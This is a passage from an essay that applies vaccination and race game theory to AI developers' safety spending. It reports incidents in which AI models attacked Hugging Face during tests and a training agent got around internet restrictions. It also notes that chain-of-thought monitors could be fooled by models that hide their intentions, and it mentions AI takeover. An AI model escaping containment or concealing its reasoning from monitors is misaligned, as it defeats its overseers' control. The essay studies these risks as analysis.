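A developer gains more from protection when its rival is likely to fail, because a developer discredited by its own accident cannot take in the rival's customers. Premise 3, that one gains less from protection as others protect themselves, therefore holds again in the last row, though by a narrow margin and for a reason unrelated to herd immunity. The sign of q depends on the difference between two amounts that nobody has measured for AI incidents.

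At a cost of 21, exactly one of the two developers invests, which is more protection than they would choose together. The investor reduces its own expected loss from 12 to 11 but raises its rival's from 12 to 20, because the rival can no longer expect to win the investor's customers. Unlike in the vaccination game, self-interest here produces too much protection for the two developers, though this counts only their own losses and not the harm an accident would do to others.

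If losses and gains add up, q drops out as before and the limit is 20 in every row. Even then, a developer that gains more than it loses from its rivals' accidents has a reason not to help prevent them. It might keep a new safety method to itself, or not disclose a fault it finds in tests from a vendor they share. Anthropic reported promptly to Irregular, which suggests that developers don't always act on this incentive.

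A developer gains from a rival's failure only if customers learn who failed. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) simulates developers and users who copy strategies that have succeeded, with journalists who report on unsafe developers. Coverage can make safe development worthwhile, but not if the reports are too unreliable, following them costs users too much, or safety itself is too expensive.

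### Competition among firms that use the same model

In Tsoy's model, everyday errors lead to similar overinvestment. For example, several travel agencies might use chatbots built on the same supplier's language model. Occasionally a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, which loses the agency money or damages its reputation. The supplier chooses how much safety training to do and bargains with each agency over the price of access. The agencies then decide how much further training to pay for before competing for customers.

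An agency with a safer chatbot has a lower cost per sale, so it can sell more, partly at its competitors' expense. Tsoy's formulas imply that for every dollar by which one agency's lower costs raise the whole industry's profit, that agency gains

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

dollars. Here m is the number of firms, and γ runs from 0, for unrelated products, towards 1, for near-identical ones. With five firms and γ at 0.5, an agency gains $2.33 and its competitors together lose $1.33. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, each chatbot ends up with about 1.5 times as much safety data as would maximise the agencies' joint profit, as long as the supplier's own training is not already enough.

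Each agency's spending also does not depend on what its competitors spend, so the agencies' choices are neither substitutes nor complements. This result assumes, as an approximation, that access to the language model does not let one firm drive the others out of the market.

Spending more than would maximise industry profit is "too much" only in a weak sense. When competition is strong enough, the agencies also spend more than would maximise the sum of profits and consumers' benefits, but this sum leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

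The result about the supplier matters more for the leading AI developers, because they sell access to their models. In Tsoy's main model, the supplier bears none of the cost of accidents and profits from safety only through the fees it charges. Those fees capture only part of what its training is worth to the agencies, so it may do less training than they would jointly be willing to pay for. The agencies cannot easily make up the difference, since each negotiates alone. The model also has only one supplier, so it does not describe rivalry between developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

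A developer gains from a rival's failure only when the failure is a lower-impact error of a kind that becomes steadily rarer with more training data. Customers misled by a travel agency's chatbot, for example, can switch to another agency. If an accident led a government to shut down every advanced model, customers would have no rival to switch to, so competition for them would give no developer a reason to prevent such an accident.

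### The price of being slower

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain how a cautious developer can lose its place in the market. Testing takes time and staff, and some products turn out to be too dangerous to release. The burden is heaviest when being first is valuable, which is not always the case, because a latecomer can learn from the leader's research and enter a market where the rules are clearer. They also doubt that the race will end. Companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, with the most pressure when they are close together. The card data are consistent with this, since Egan and colleagues found that switching between providers increased around major model releases. A developer that delays a release for safety reasons could lose customers even if no company ever wins the race.

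In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues model two players racing for a prize. A player who skips safety precautions moves s times as fast as one who takes them, but risks a disaster that takes away everything it has won. The probability of disaster is p if the player skips precautions throughout.

When the prize is large and close, it outweighs everything the players earn along the way. Suppose it is worth 100 per round to a player who wins it alone at the safe speed. Two safe players finish together and get 50 each. Two unsafe players also share the prize, but they reach it s times as fast and keep it only with probability 1 − p, so each expects 50s(1 − p). If an unsafe player races a safe one, the unsafe player takes the whole prize and expects 100s(1 − p), while the safe player gets nothing.

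Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones when p, the risk of disaster, is above 1 − 1/s, where s is the unsafe player's relative speed. But players who learn from what succeeds adopt safety only if it does better on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents. This requires 50 to exceed 150s(1 − p), so p has to be above 1 − 1/(3s). If an unsafe player is 1.5 times as fast, mutual safety is better for both players above a risk of 33%, but players who learn this way favour safety only above 78%. At a risk of 50%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because two safe players get 50 each and two unsafe ones expect 37.5 each, but a player who defects against a safe opponent expects 75.

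Players invest too little in safety here even though a disaster harms only the player who took the risk. The race alone is enough to cause this, even without premise 2 (that protection lowers the risk to others). Seeing developers neglect safety is therefore not enough to conclude that they are free-riding on one another.

If the prize is remote, the market in each round is what matters, and the same model allows for business moving from one player to the other. Faster players get a larger share of the market, but customers may find out that a player is unsafe and refuse its product, leaving the whole market to its rival. The table gives average earnings per round before any disaster, for a market worth 4, precautions costing 1 and an unsafe player 1.5 times as fast as a safe one.

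| Player's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, customers never find out | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe, customers never find out | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Safe, customers find out half the time | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe, customers find out half the time | 1.2 | 1.5 |

When customers never find out, a player earns more by being unsafe, whether its rival is safe or unsafe. When they find out half the time, a player does better by being safe against an unsafe rival and unsafe against a safe one, so choices are strategic substitutes, as in the last row of the table for partial protection. A safe player also earns more against an unsafe rival (1.8) than against another safe one (1.0), so it would rather its rival stayed unsafe.

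Players in this model never react to each other during a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds two strategies that do, in a model built to interpret its experiment with human players. Both strategies respond to the opponent's last move, but one starts safe and the other starts unsafe. Unsafe play always dominates when the private risk is at most 10%. At a maximum of 60%, the strategy that starts unsafe does best, and at 90% the one that starts safe does. The predicted shares of unsafe choices in these three cases are 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). The share is still 98.0% in the second case because two players who start unsafe and then respond to each other's last move have no reason to switch to safe play.

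### Races on networks

Cimpeanu and colleagues also run their race on networks, so their model is formally the closest to the networked vaccination game. But linked players in their model compete with each other and can copy each other's strategy, and nothing harmful passes between them as infection does in the vaccination game.

The simulations have between 100 and 1,024 players, who begin with randomly assigned strategies. Each player races all its neighbours and adds up the results. A randomly chosen player then compares its total with one neighbour's, and the better the neighbour has done, the more likely the player is to copy its strategy. On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, unsafe development is about as common as when everyone races everyone. On scale-free networks, where a few players have many neighbours, it is much rarer under most conditions.

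The hubs probably account for this. A hub in 20 races collects 20 sets of winnings, so its neighbours tend to copy it whether it is safe or unsafe. In the example with a 50% risk of disaster, once all its neighbours have copied it, a safe hub earns 50 per race and an unsafe one earns 37.5. Being copied therefore favours safe hubs over unsafe ones.

The hubs lose their preference for safety in the long race and lean towards speed, whether or not that is best for everyone. But they remain influential. When Cimpeanu and colleagues fixed the largest hub's strategy as safe, which changed only 0.1% of the population, everyone else usually became safe too. This also slowed development when the risk was low and speed would have benefited everyone.

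For AI developers, the result depends on whether a hub's winnings grow with its number of links. When the simulations divide each player's total by its number of links, the advantage of scale-free networks almost vanishes. A company that competes in 20 separate markets might earn 20 prizes, but the divided total better describes a company that faces 20 rivals for the same customers, because it has only one market to win.

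The race model gives little support to the claim that voluntary protection fails most seriously at the hubs, because the hubs are the safer players in the short race. A network of who competes with whom also does not show who can harm whom. Neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the incidents in Irregular's tests followed a link between competitors. A realistic model of AI developers would probably need two networks, one for competition and one for harm.

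### Slowing down together

In all these races, a disaster harms whoever took the risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, consider a disaster that ruins everybody. Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the more capable firm sets the frontier. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a firm at full speed.

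A disaster can happen only when the frontier is above the threshold. It can then happen at any moment, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap between the frontier and the threshold widens. The disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm moved too far ahead. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate a and shrinks with its rival's at rate b, where a is larger than b. Development is free, so the only reason to slow down is the risk of disaster.

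For illustration, let g be 0.6, a 0.5 and b 0.3, and measure time in years. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of a − b, or 0.2 a year. If both keep exactly to the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at g(a − b), or 0.12 a year, without risk. Racing adds 0.08 a year to growth, so a constant disaster rate of 0.08 a year cancels out the advantage. In general, joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

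effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

The actual risk of disaster may rise as the race goes on. The effective hazard is the constant disaster rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual risk does.

This condition means that pacing is worth more than racing, but one firm might still gain by breaking away, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh therefore prove separately that neither firm would. In their pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races to catch up. If one firm speeds up from a tie, the other sees it and follows at full speed, so the first never gains a useful lead and both end up racing, which is worth less than pacing. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium from 0.08 upwards.

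Racing also remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of (1 − g)a, which is 0.20 in the example. When both firms slow down, each gives up growth from its own progress but avoids some of the damage from its rival's progress. A leader that slows down alone gives up the same growth while its rival carries on as before, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only at a higher risk.

| Effective hazard per year | Pacing is an equilibrium | Racing is an equilibrium |
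|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | No | Yes |
| 0.08 to 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.20 | Yes | No |

Between the two limits, the firms have a coordination problem like that of two developers considering partial protection at a cost of 17. Each would pace if it expected the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Even that small loss would lead a firm that cares only about profit to race if it expected its rival to.

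Stronger rivalry widens this middle range. If b is 0.4 instead of 0.3, the lower limit falls to 0.04 and the upper limit stays at 0.20, so the firms have more reason to want a joint slowdown but are no more willing to start one alone. Faster safety progress lowers both limits. With b at 0.3 and g at 0.8, they are 0.04 and 0.10, because firms that keep to the threshold can move at nearly full speed.

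The firms in this model cannot speed up safety progress by spending money on it, though. They can only wait for it, so the model describes when competitors would hold back, not how much they would spend on safety research. The firms also have to start waiting early enough, because existing capabilities above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause. If the frontier is too far ahead, both firms race even under the pacing strategy.

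### Progress that rivals cannot see

A firm can respond to its rival's acceleration only if it notices it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model earns nothing, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival. A firm that secretly races throughout the lag builds a lead of (1 − g) times the lag. The rival will start racing once it sees the lead, but cannot catch up.

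Below the lower limit, pacing fails with any lag, and above the upper limit it can hold with any lag. Between the limits, provided that the risk never rises above the upper one, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. Their formula gives these results for the example, with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 0.3 a year.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
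|---|---|
| 0.08 | None |
| 0.09 | About 6 months |
| 0.10 | About 1 year |
| 0.12 | About 2 years |
| 0.15 | About 4 years |
| 0.20 or more | Any |

Secrecy does the most damage when the case for slowing down is only slightly stronger than the case for racing. Outside evaluators who report on a company's internal models would in effect shorten the lag. Joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every lag, however high the hazard. However, Fudenberg and Koh use a less demanding definition of equilibrium here than in the version without a lag.

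The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that undeployed models create no risk. If undeployed models can cause the disaster, a firm that races in secret puts itself at risk immediately, which gives it a reason not to. But it also puts its rival at risk, and the rival cannot tell that the danger has risen.

### A race with one prize

Askell and colleagues list large shared losses among five conditions that make it easier for AI companies to cooperate, and Fudenberg and Koh's results are consistent with this. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion for a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform every human cognitive task. In Tan's model, whichever of the two players deploys it first takes almost everything.

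Suppose that deploying first is worth 100 and that either player's deployment carries the same 10% risk of a disaster in which each player loses 2,000. A player that deploys expects 100 − 200, or −100. If it waits and the rival deploys, it expects 0 − 200, or −200. Deploying is better by 100, and still would be if the disaster's losses were ten times as large, because the player faces the same expected loss either way. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the disaster's losses grow. Tan also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, because the prize remains afterwards.

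The two models differ on whether one player's restraint reduces the danger. In Tan's race, waiting doesn't reduce it because the rival will deploy anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses holds back the frontier, at least until its rival catches up. Tan draws a similar contrast with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the loss from the disaster would exceed the first mover's gain. A single developer far in front could reduce the risk by pausing, but if several developers were close together, the frontier would keep moving when any one of them stopped, which is closer to Tan's race.

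Tan's result also requires second place to be almost worthless, which has not been true of the market so far. Egan and colleagues find that the leading models' capabilities have converged and that consumers increasingly treat them as substitutes. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races when advanced AI may support several products side by side, and lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as an open question. Egan and colleagues note that a developer could still gain lasting market power if its models reached a quality that rivals could not match. The closer the market came to that, the more a developer would lose by delaying for safety.

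## Whether people and firms behave as the models predict

The vaccination game predicts that people will protect themselves less as others protect themselves more. Economists and psychologists have tested this with volunteers who play such games for money. The volunteers do free-ride, but much less than the theory predicts, and a player's own last infection often affects that player's choice more than what the other players are doing. Nobody can run a comparable experiment on AI developers, so the evidence about them comes from what a few companies did after the incidents of 2026.

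### Free riding for small stakes

In *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, Ibuka, Li and colleagues (2014) had 269 American students play 24 rounds of a flu game in groups of eight to ten. In each round, a player could buy a vaccine for 20 or 60 points, with two points worth one cent. An unvaccinated player who caught flu lost between 100 and 400 points, and the vaccine halved both the risk and the loss. Players had a table showing how the risk fell as more of the group vaccinated, and after each round they learned how many had done so.

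In Ibuka and colleagues' vaccination game, players vaccinated 53% of the time. A player's chance of vaccinating fell by 19 percentage points as uptake among the other players in the previous round rose from 0% to 100%. The drop was larger in rounds with a high risk of infection.

| Others who vaccinated in the previous round | High-risk rounds: risk without the vaccine if others repeat their choices | High-risk rounds: chance of vaccinating | Low-risk rounds: risk without the vaccine if others repeat their choices | Low-risk rounds: chance of vaccinating |
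|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83% | 80% | 42% |
| All | 1–3% | 57% | 0% | 29% |

A player who cared only about points and expected the others to repeat their choices would nearly always vaccinate in the first row and never in the second. Real players' choices shifted in the same direction, but by much less. Their weaker response may have been partly sensible, since a player who sees high uptake in one round can expect others to cut back in the next.

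In *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, Lim and Zhang (2020) directly measured how far players' choices were from equilibrium. They put 384 students in Hong Kong into groups of eight and reshuffled the groups after each of 20 rounds. The instructions described a "shield" that gave complete protection against turning red. In the equilibrium, each player buys the shield with a certain probability. The table restates the four versions of the game in terms of relative cost, r.

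| r | R0 | Shields needed for herd immunity | Uptake, predicted | Uptake, observed | Herd immunity reached, predicted | Herd immunity reached, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 2 | 4 of 8 | 0% | 24% | 0% | 9% |
| 0.13 | 2 | 4 of 8 | 52% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| 0.31 | 4 | 6 of 8 | 68% | 60% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.06 | 4 | 6 of 8 | 89% | 74% | 95% | 67% |

Uptake rose when the shield was cheaper or the disease more infectious, as the theory predicts. But players sometimes bought the shield when it wasn't worth the price, and often went without it when it was well worth buying. Simple mistakes would produce this pattern, because they can only raise uptake where the theory predicts zero, and mostly lower it where the theory predicts 89%. The pattern is the reverse of what Hota and Sundaram predict for people who misjudge probabilities.

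Lim and Zhang conclude that voluntary vaccination can nearly eliminate a disease if the benefit is large enough. Yet a third of the groups fell short of herd immunity even at the lowest relative cost tested, where protection cost a sixteenth of the loss it guarded against. Each group had eight members, close to the number of leading AI developers, so some firms that ought to adopt a safety measure may not do so even when it is cheap.

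The results also depended on how risk falls as uptake rises. In the third version of the game, Lim and Zhang replaced the disease model's curve with a straight line. Predicted uptake dropped from 68% to 50%, and observed uptake also dropped significantly. Nobody knows the shape of this curve for AI incidents.

### Who vaccinates, and why

Self-interest can also lead the wrong people to vaccinate. In *Using Game Theory to Examine Incentives in Influenza Vaccination Behavior*, Chapman and colleagues (2012) assigned some players to be "young" and others "elderly". Vaccinating the young did more for herd immunity, but the disease was more harmful to the elderly. More of the elderly than the young vaccinated when players were paid according to their own points. Paying them according to the group's points reversed this, and the groups scored higher.

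Rutgers University, where Chapman worked, reports a sample of 287 students and quotes Chapman as saying that their behaviour was "a lot less extreme than the theoretical model". Under group pay, the model predicted that every young player and no elderly player would vaccinate. A developer whose failures mostly harm other people is in the position of the young players. The experiment suggests that how much it pays for those failures could change its behaviour considerably, though not completely.

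Böhm, Betsch and Korn (2016), in *Selfish-rational non-vaccination*, introduced the I-Vax game, which several later experiments have used. Their players also responded strategically to the incentives, but those who cared more about other people vaccinated more often. In *Heterogeneous vulnerability and vaccination behavior* (2025), uptake was in line with the Nash equilibrium and higher among the more vulnerable, but some players always vaccinated, whatever the others did.

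Böhm, Betsch and Korn also found that harm from the vaccine influenced players more than harm from the disease. Psychologists call this omission bias, a tendency to mind harm from acting more than harm from doing nothing. A developer with the same bias would give more weight to the loss from delaying a release than to an equally large expected loss from an accident.

A later experiment with the same game suggests the opposite. Girardini, Stopczynski and colleagues (2024), in *Using Smartphones to Study Vaccination Decisions in the Wild*, gave phones to 494 students at a Danish university and let an imaginary disease spread by Bluetooth whenever two of them came close. Each of the 12 rounds lasted a week. Students who skipped the vaccine and fell ill had 6.7 times the odds of vaccinating in the next round as those who skipped it and stayed well. In the study's baseline conditions, this means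 the probability of vaccinating rose from about 16% to 57%. Students who had vaccinated were about equally likely to do so again whether or not they had suffered side effects. Students lost more points on average from falling ill than from side effects, which may explain the difference from the earlier result.

In the rounds where the phones showed how many other students had vaccinated, this number had no clear effect on students' choices. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out either strong free riding or strong imitation. Girardini and colleagues call their analysis exploratory because some outbreaks died out by chance and students lost interest over the term. Ibuka and colleagues also found that each past infection made a player about 7 percentage points more likely to vaccinate, whereas infections among the rest of the group had no significant effect after accounting for uptake.

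### Getting stuck when protection is partial

When firms that invest in protection are still exposed to others' failures, in theory an industry can settle at either high or low investment, and a few early investors may lead the rest to invest. Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, tested a game in which one player's failure to invest in security could cancel out the benefit of another's investment. When everyone chose at the same time, players often failed to reach the high-security outcome, even though it would have made all of them better off.

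Players coordinated better when they could move one after another, in an order they chose. The remaining players could then respond to an investment already made instead of relying on a promise. Players also invested more often when their own decision could prevent the largest single threat they faced. This agrees with the limit on spending for partial protection, p(L − q), which is higher when less of the expected loss comes from outside.

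If protection costs more, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2007) had people play this game repeatedly. Players differed in their underlying willingness to invest, and this willingness changed over time. Their choices depended partly on the role of chance in the losses, but more on whether they could learn what the other player had chosen. AI developers seldom see what their rivals spend on safety, so they may behave differently from players who can see each other's choices.

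### Outbreaks, scares and mistrust

Outside the laboratory, uptake responds to both disease and fear of the vaccine. In England and Wales, coverage of the whooping cough vaccine fell from about 80% to about 30% during the 1970s, after reports that the vaccine caused brain damage. Coverage passed 90% by the early 1990s, after two large epidemics, though official campaigns and reassuring evidence about the vaccine also helped. In England, coverage of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fell from just over 90% to about 80% in the years after a 1998 paper, since retracted, linked it to autism.

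Mistrust looks like a better explanation of these collapses than free riding. A parent who believes that a vaccine causes brain damage isn't taking advantage of other people's immunity. Free riding should correct itself, because the risk of infection rises as coverage falls, which gives parents a stronger reason to vaccinate.

The game can accommodate mistrust, because people decide based on the cost they believe they face. In the worked example with an R0 of 5, raising the perceived relative cost from 0.2 to 0.7 lowers uptake from 75% to 33%, a fall almost as large as the one in whooping cough coverage. At the lower cost, free riding alone keeps uptake only 5 points below the herd immunity threshold. So the critics are probably right about the large falls, but free riding may explain why coverage stays slightly below the threshold even when people trust the vaccine. Ibuka and colleagues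 gave their players the exact risks and still found free riding, so it can occur without misinformation.

Knowing that others have vaccinated can encourage free riding. Korn (2020), in *Vaccination as social interaction*, had 96 people play the I-Vax game and then imagine that a group of refugees was joining their own group. The more of the newcomers had vaccinated, the less willing the players were to vaccinate themselves, especially in groups that had previously vaccinated a lot. The players were responding to imaginary situations, but they had just learned how the game worked.

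Telling people that vaccination coverage is high can lead them to free ride, but *Bandwagoning, free‐riding and heterogeneity in influenza vaccine decisions* (Galizzi, Lau and colleagues, 2022) points out that it can also persuade them to follow the majority. *Health Games* (Böhm, Betsch and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis of 43 studies with 101,720 participants, in which explaining that vaccination protects others raised willingness to vaccinate slightly, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. Interactive simulations and virtual reality had more than twice that effect.

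Many people also misunderstand how their choice affects others. *Prosocial polio vaccination in Israel* uses a survey of 1,015 parents about a 2013 campaign intended largely to protect other people. The game-theoretic model that best fitted their answers assumed that parents wanted to help others but that only some understood the campaign's purpose.

Developers know far more about their products than parents know about vaccines, but they too disagree about the risks. A developer that thinks warnings about AI are exaggerated will spend little on safety no matter what its rivals do, and an outsider could easily mistake this for free riding.

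### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI added precautions after the attack on Hugging Face, much like the students who got vaccinated after falling ill. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the changes. At first, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication.

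OpenAI also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems. Its monitoring had concentrated on the runs it considered most dangerous, but it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for any model above a certain level of capability. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and must otherwise pause the run (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

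The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. This is a rare public figure for the cost of a safety measure, but OpenAI does not say how much computing the percentage applies to or how large a loss the monitoring might prevent. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the relative cost, r.

OpenAI cites both the attack and its findings about Astra, one of its upcoming models, as reasons for the changes. On August 7, it determined that Astra might have hacking abilities that its safety policy classes as critical, and it paused internal work on the model until it could meet stricter security requirements (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). We therefore can't tell how much OpenAI would have done after the attack alone.

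These measures did not prevent another failure. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped any use of them that involved tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates this pause from September 20 to October 1. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that by late October the company had decided to allow no internet access while training its most advanced models. The November document adds that a central system can now stop a run's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

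In the standard disease model, a person who recovers is immune. But OpenAI had a second escape within about two months of disclosing the first, and it tightened its protection after each one. A developer that learns from its escapes may end up well protected, but only after other organisations have suffered some of the harm.

### Developers without an incident of their own

If a company changes after its own incident, that shows little about whether incidents affect other developers. New safety spending at a developer that had no incident of its own would be better evidence, but it is scarce because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed incidents by September 18.

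The nearest case is Anthropic's review of its test records after OpenAI's disclosure, but searching old records costs much less than stopping a training run. Anthropic also did not copy OpenAI's pause in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its commitment to safety had not changed and that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic had already had incidents of its own when it delayed training in November, so that delay is not a clean test either.

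Having more firms to study would help only a little. Suppose two of five comparable developers had incidents, and only those two then raised their safety spending. If incidents had no effect and two of the five raised their spending at random, this perfect match would still occur one time in ten.

Government pressure makes the comparison harder still. A developer that raised its spending after July may have been responding to the threat of new restrictions rather than to its rival's accident. Safety budgets are also mostly private, so outsiders learn mainly of the measures companies choose to announce. A firm may announce an old plan after an incident, or spend more without saying so.

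### Whether warnings determine the level of safety

When a vaccine makes a disease rare, people see fewer cases and demand for the vaccine falls. An argument that appeared in September 2026 applies the same reasoning to AI safety. AI companies, on this view, spend as much on safety as their commercial interests justify, so if a charity pays for work a company would soon have done itself, the company saves the money. Awareness of risk may also rise and fall as demand for a vaccine does. Incidents alarm companies, governments and the public, who respond with more safety work and stricter rules. Incidents then become rarer and the alarm fades. According to this argument, OpenAI's safety work had fallen behind its models' growing abilities, and the attack on Hugging Face brought it back up.

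If this is right, outsiders who prevent visible failures may displace safety work that those failures would have brought about. Suppose that there would be D incidents a year with no safety work, that outsiders prevent e of them, and that developers prevent k for every one that still occurs. The number that still occurs is then

remaining incidents = (D − e) / (1 + k)

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 50 and k is 4. If outsiders do nothing, developers prevent 40 incidents and 10 remain. If outsiders prevent 10, developers prevent only 32, and 8 remain. The drop in prevention by developers offsets four fifths of what the outsiders prevented.

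In the basic vaccination game, outside vaccination fully displaces voluntary vaccination. If a charity vaccinates 20% of the population in the worked example, voluntary vaccination drops from 75% to 55% and the total stays at 75%. Real players responded much less in the experiment by Ibuka and colleagues, where 10 extra percentage points of uptake among the others lowered a player's chance of vaccinating by only about 2 points. If developers responded as weakly, their cutbacks would offset less than a fifth of the effect of outside safety work. No one has measured this for developers, and a company with a finance department may adjust its spending more carefully than a student playing for a few dollars.

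The argument also holds only if concern comes mainly from visible incidents. OpenAI's decisions about Astra are evidence against this, because the company acted before the model had harmed anyone, based on a judgement about what the model could do. Tests of dangerous abilities can therefore raise awareness without an accident. Safety work also doesn't always remove warnings. Anthropic's review uncovered break-ins that the company had missed, and better monitoring should lead to more such discoveries.

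Some safety measures could reduce warnings of danger without reducing the danger itself. OpenAI's new monitors partly rely on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fortune notes that research, some of it by Anthropic, has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. If training taught a model to hide its intentions, the monitors would raise fewer alerts even though the model was no safer. OpenAI says it designed its training to make this unlikely.

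It is too early to know whether developers' efforts will fade in a quiet period. In the smartphone study, students who had vaccinated in one round had about eight times the odds of vaccinating in the next, compared with students who had neither vaccinated nor fallen ill, which is some reason to doubt that the efforts will fade. Some of OpenAI's changes may also last because a company that has rebuilt its research systems to keep models off the internet saves little by undoing the work. Monitoring is an ongoing expense, though, and a company could cut it as soon as the danger seemed to have passed.

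Proponents of the argument favour work that does not remove warnings, such as political advocacy, methods for verifying treaties and ambitious research on making AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals. They accept that relying on warnings makes sense only while AI systems are too weak to take over, because after that a failure might leave nobody able to respond. Even before then, a warning may harm people who had no say, as at Hugging Face.

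## Which remedies carry over

If outside safety work partly replaces work developers would have done anyway, a lasting remedy has to change developers' incentives. Health authorities pay people to get vaccinated, require vaccination, or first vaccinate the people who have the most contacts. Each of these has a counterpart for AI developers, but a remedy that works for one kind of harm can be useless against another, and some can make matters worse.

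| Remedy | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Charge or liability for harm to others | Direct harm and complete protection | Some firms cannot pay for the harm they cause |
| Subsidy to one firm | Partial protection and research | With complete protection, other firms may cut back |
| Minimum standard for all | Partial protection | Can lower safety if it covers only part of a supply chain |
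| Compulsory insurance | Rare, very large accidents | Insurers may not see how careful a firm is |
| Audits of shared suppliers | Common causes | The auditor may become a shared weakness |
| Industry inspection body | Shared reactions | Probably needs a regulator behind it |
| Agreement to slow down | Rivalry | Secrecy, antitrust law and firms that do not join |

### Charges and subsidies

People who vaccinate too little ignore the benefit to others, and economists often propose to correct this by charging people for the harm their choices do to others. La (2017), in *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security*, works out the right charge for a large network in which some firms have many more links than others. Outsiders attack the firms, and any firm that succumbs may then attack its neighbours. Security spending makes a firm less likely to succumb to attacks from either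 source, so protection is complete and choices are strategic substitutes.

Call a firm's chance of succumbing to an attack its vulnerability. Suppose that the number of attacks arriving from each neighbour grows with the neighbours' average vulnerability raised to a power b. If b is 1, neighbours that are twice as vulnerable send twice as many attacks, and if b is 2, they send four times as many. La's formulas imply that when one firm becomes slightly more vulnerable, the extra losses to other firms are b times the firm's own extra losses from its neighbours' attacks. The right charge is therefore

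charge = b × the firm's losses from attacks by its neighbours

For illustration, suppose that all firms are identical, b is 1, and a firm that spends an amount a on security has a vulnerability of 1/(1 + a). If no firm spent anything, each would lose 1 to outside attackers and 60 to its neighbours.

| | Spending per firm | Losses from attacks | Total cost per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 3 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
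| With the charge | 4 | 2.6 | 6.6 |

The second row is the best possible outcome for the group. The table leaves out the charge of 2.4 per firm because a government could return the money. If it kept the money, each firm would be worse off than with no charge. Returning the money in equal shares works well in a large network, but with only five developers, each would get back a fifth of its own charge, which would weaken the incentive.

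The charge rises with a firm's number of links, so hubs pay the most without anyone having to single them out. La also finds in simulations that self-interested firms fall further short of the best outcome when b is larger and the network is denser. The charge is guaranteed to lead to the best outcome only if the total harm from vulnerability keeps growing fast enough. If attacks level off once neighbours are very vulnerable, firms facing the charge could settle at more than one level of spending.

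La's charge works poorly for AI developers because it uses the harm a firm suffers from others to estimate the harm it does to them. This makes sense for malware, since a firm that catches it easily also passes it on easily. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face when no other developer's models had attacked OpenAI, so the charge for that harm would have been zero. For direct harm, the charge should be based on the harm a firm causes, as it can be under liability law.

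The effect of a subsidy depends even more on the kind of protection. In the earlier example, two developers each have a 20% chance of causing an accident. When complete protection costs 30, one developer invests and the other free-rides. If a government pays the free rider 11 to invest, the most the first developer is willing to pay drops from 44 to 20, so it stops investing, and the government has spent 11 without making the industry safer.

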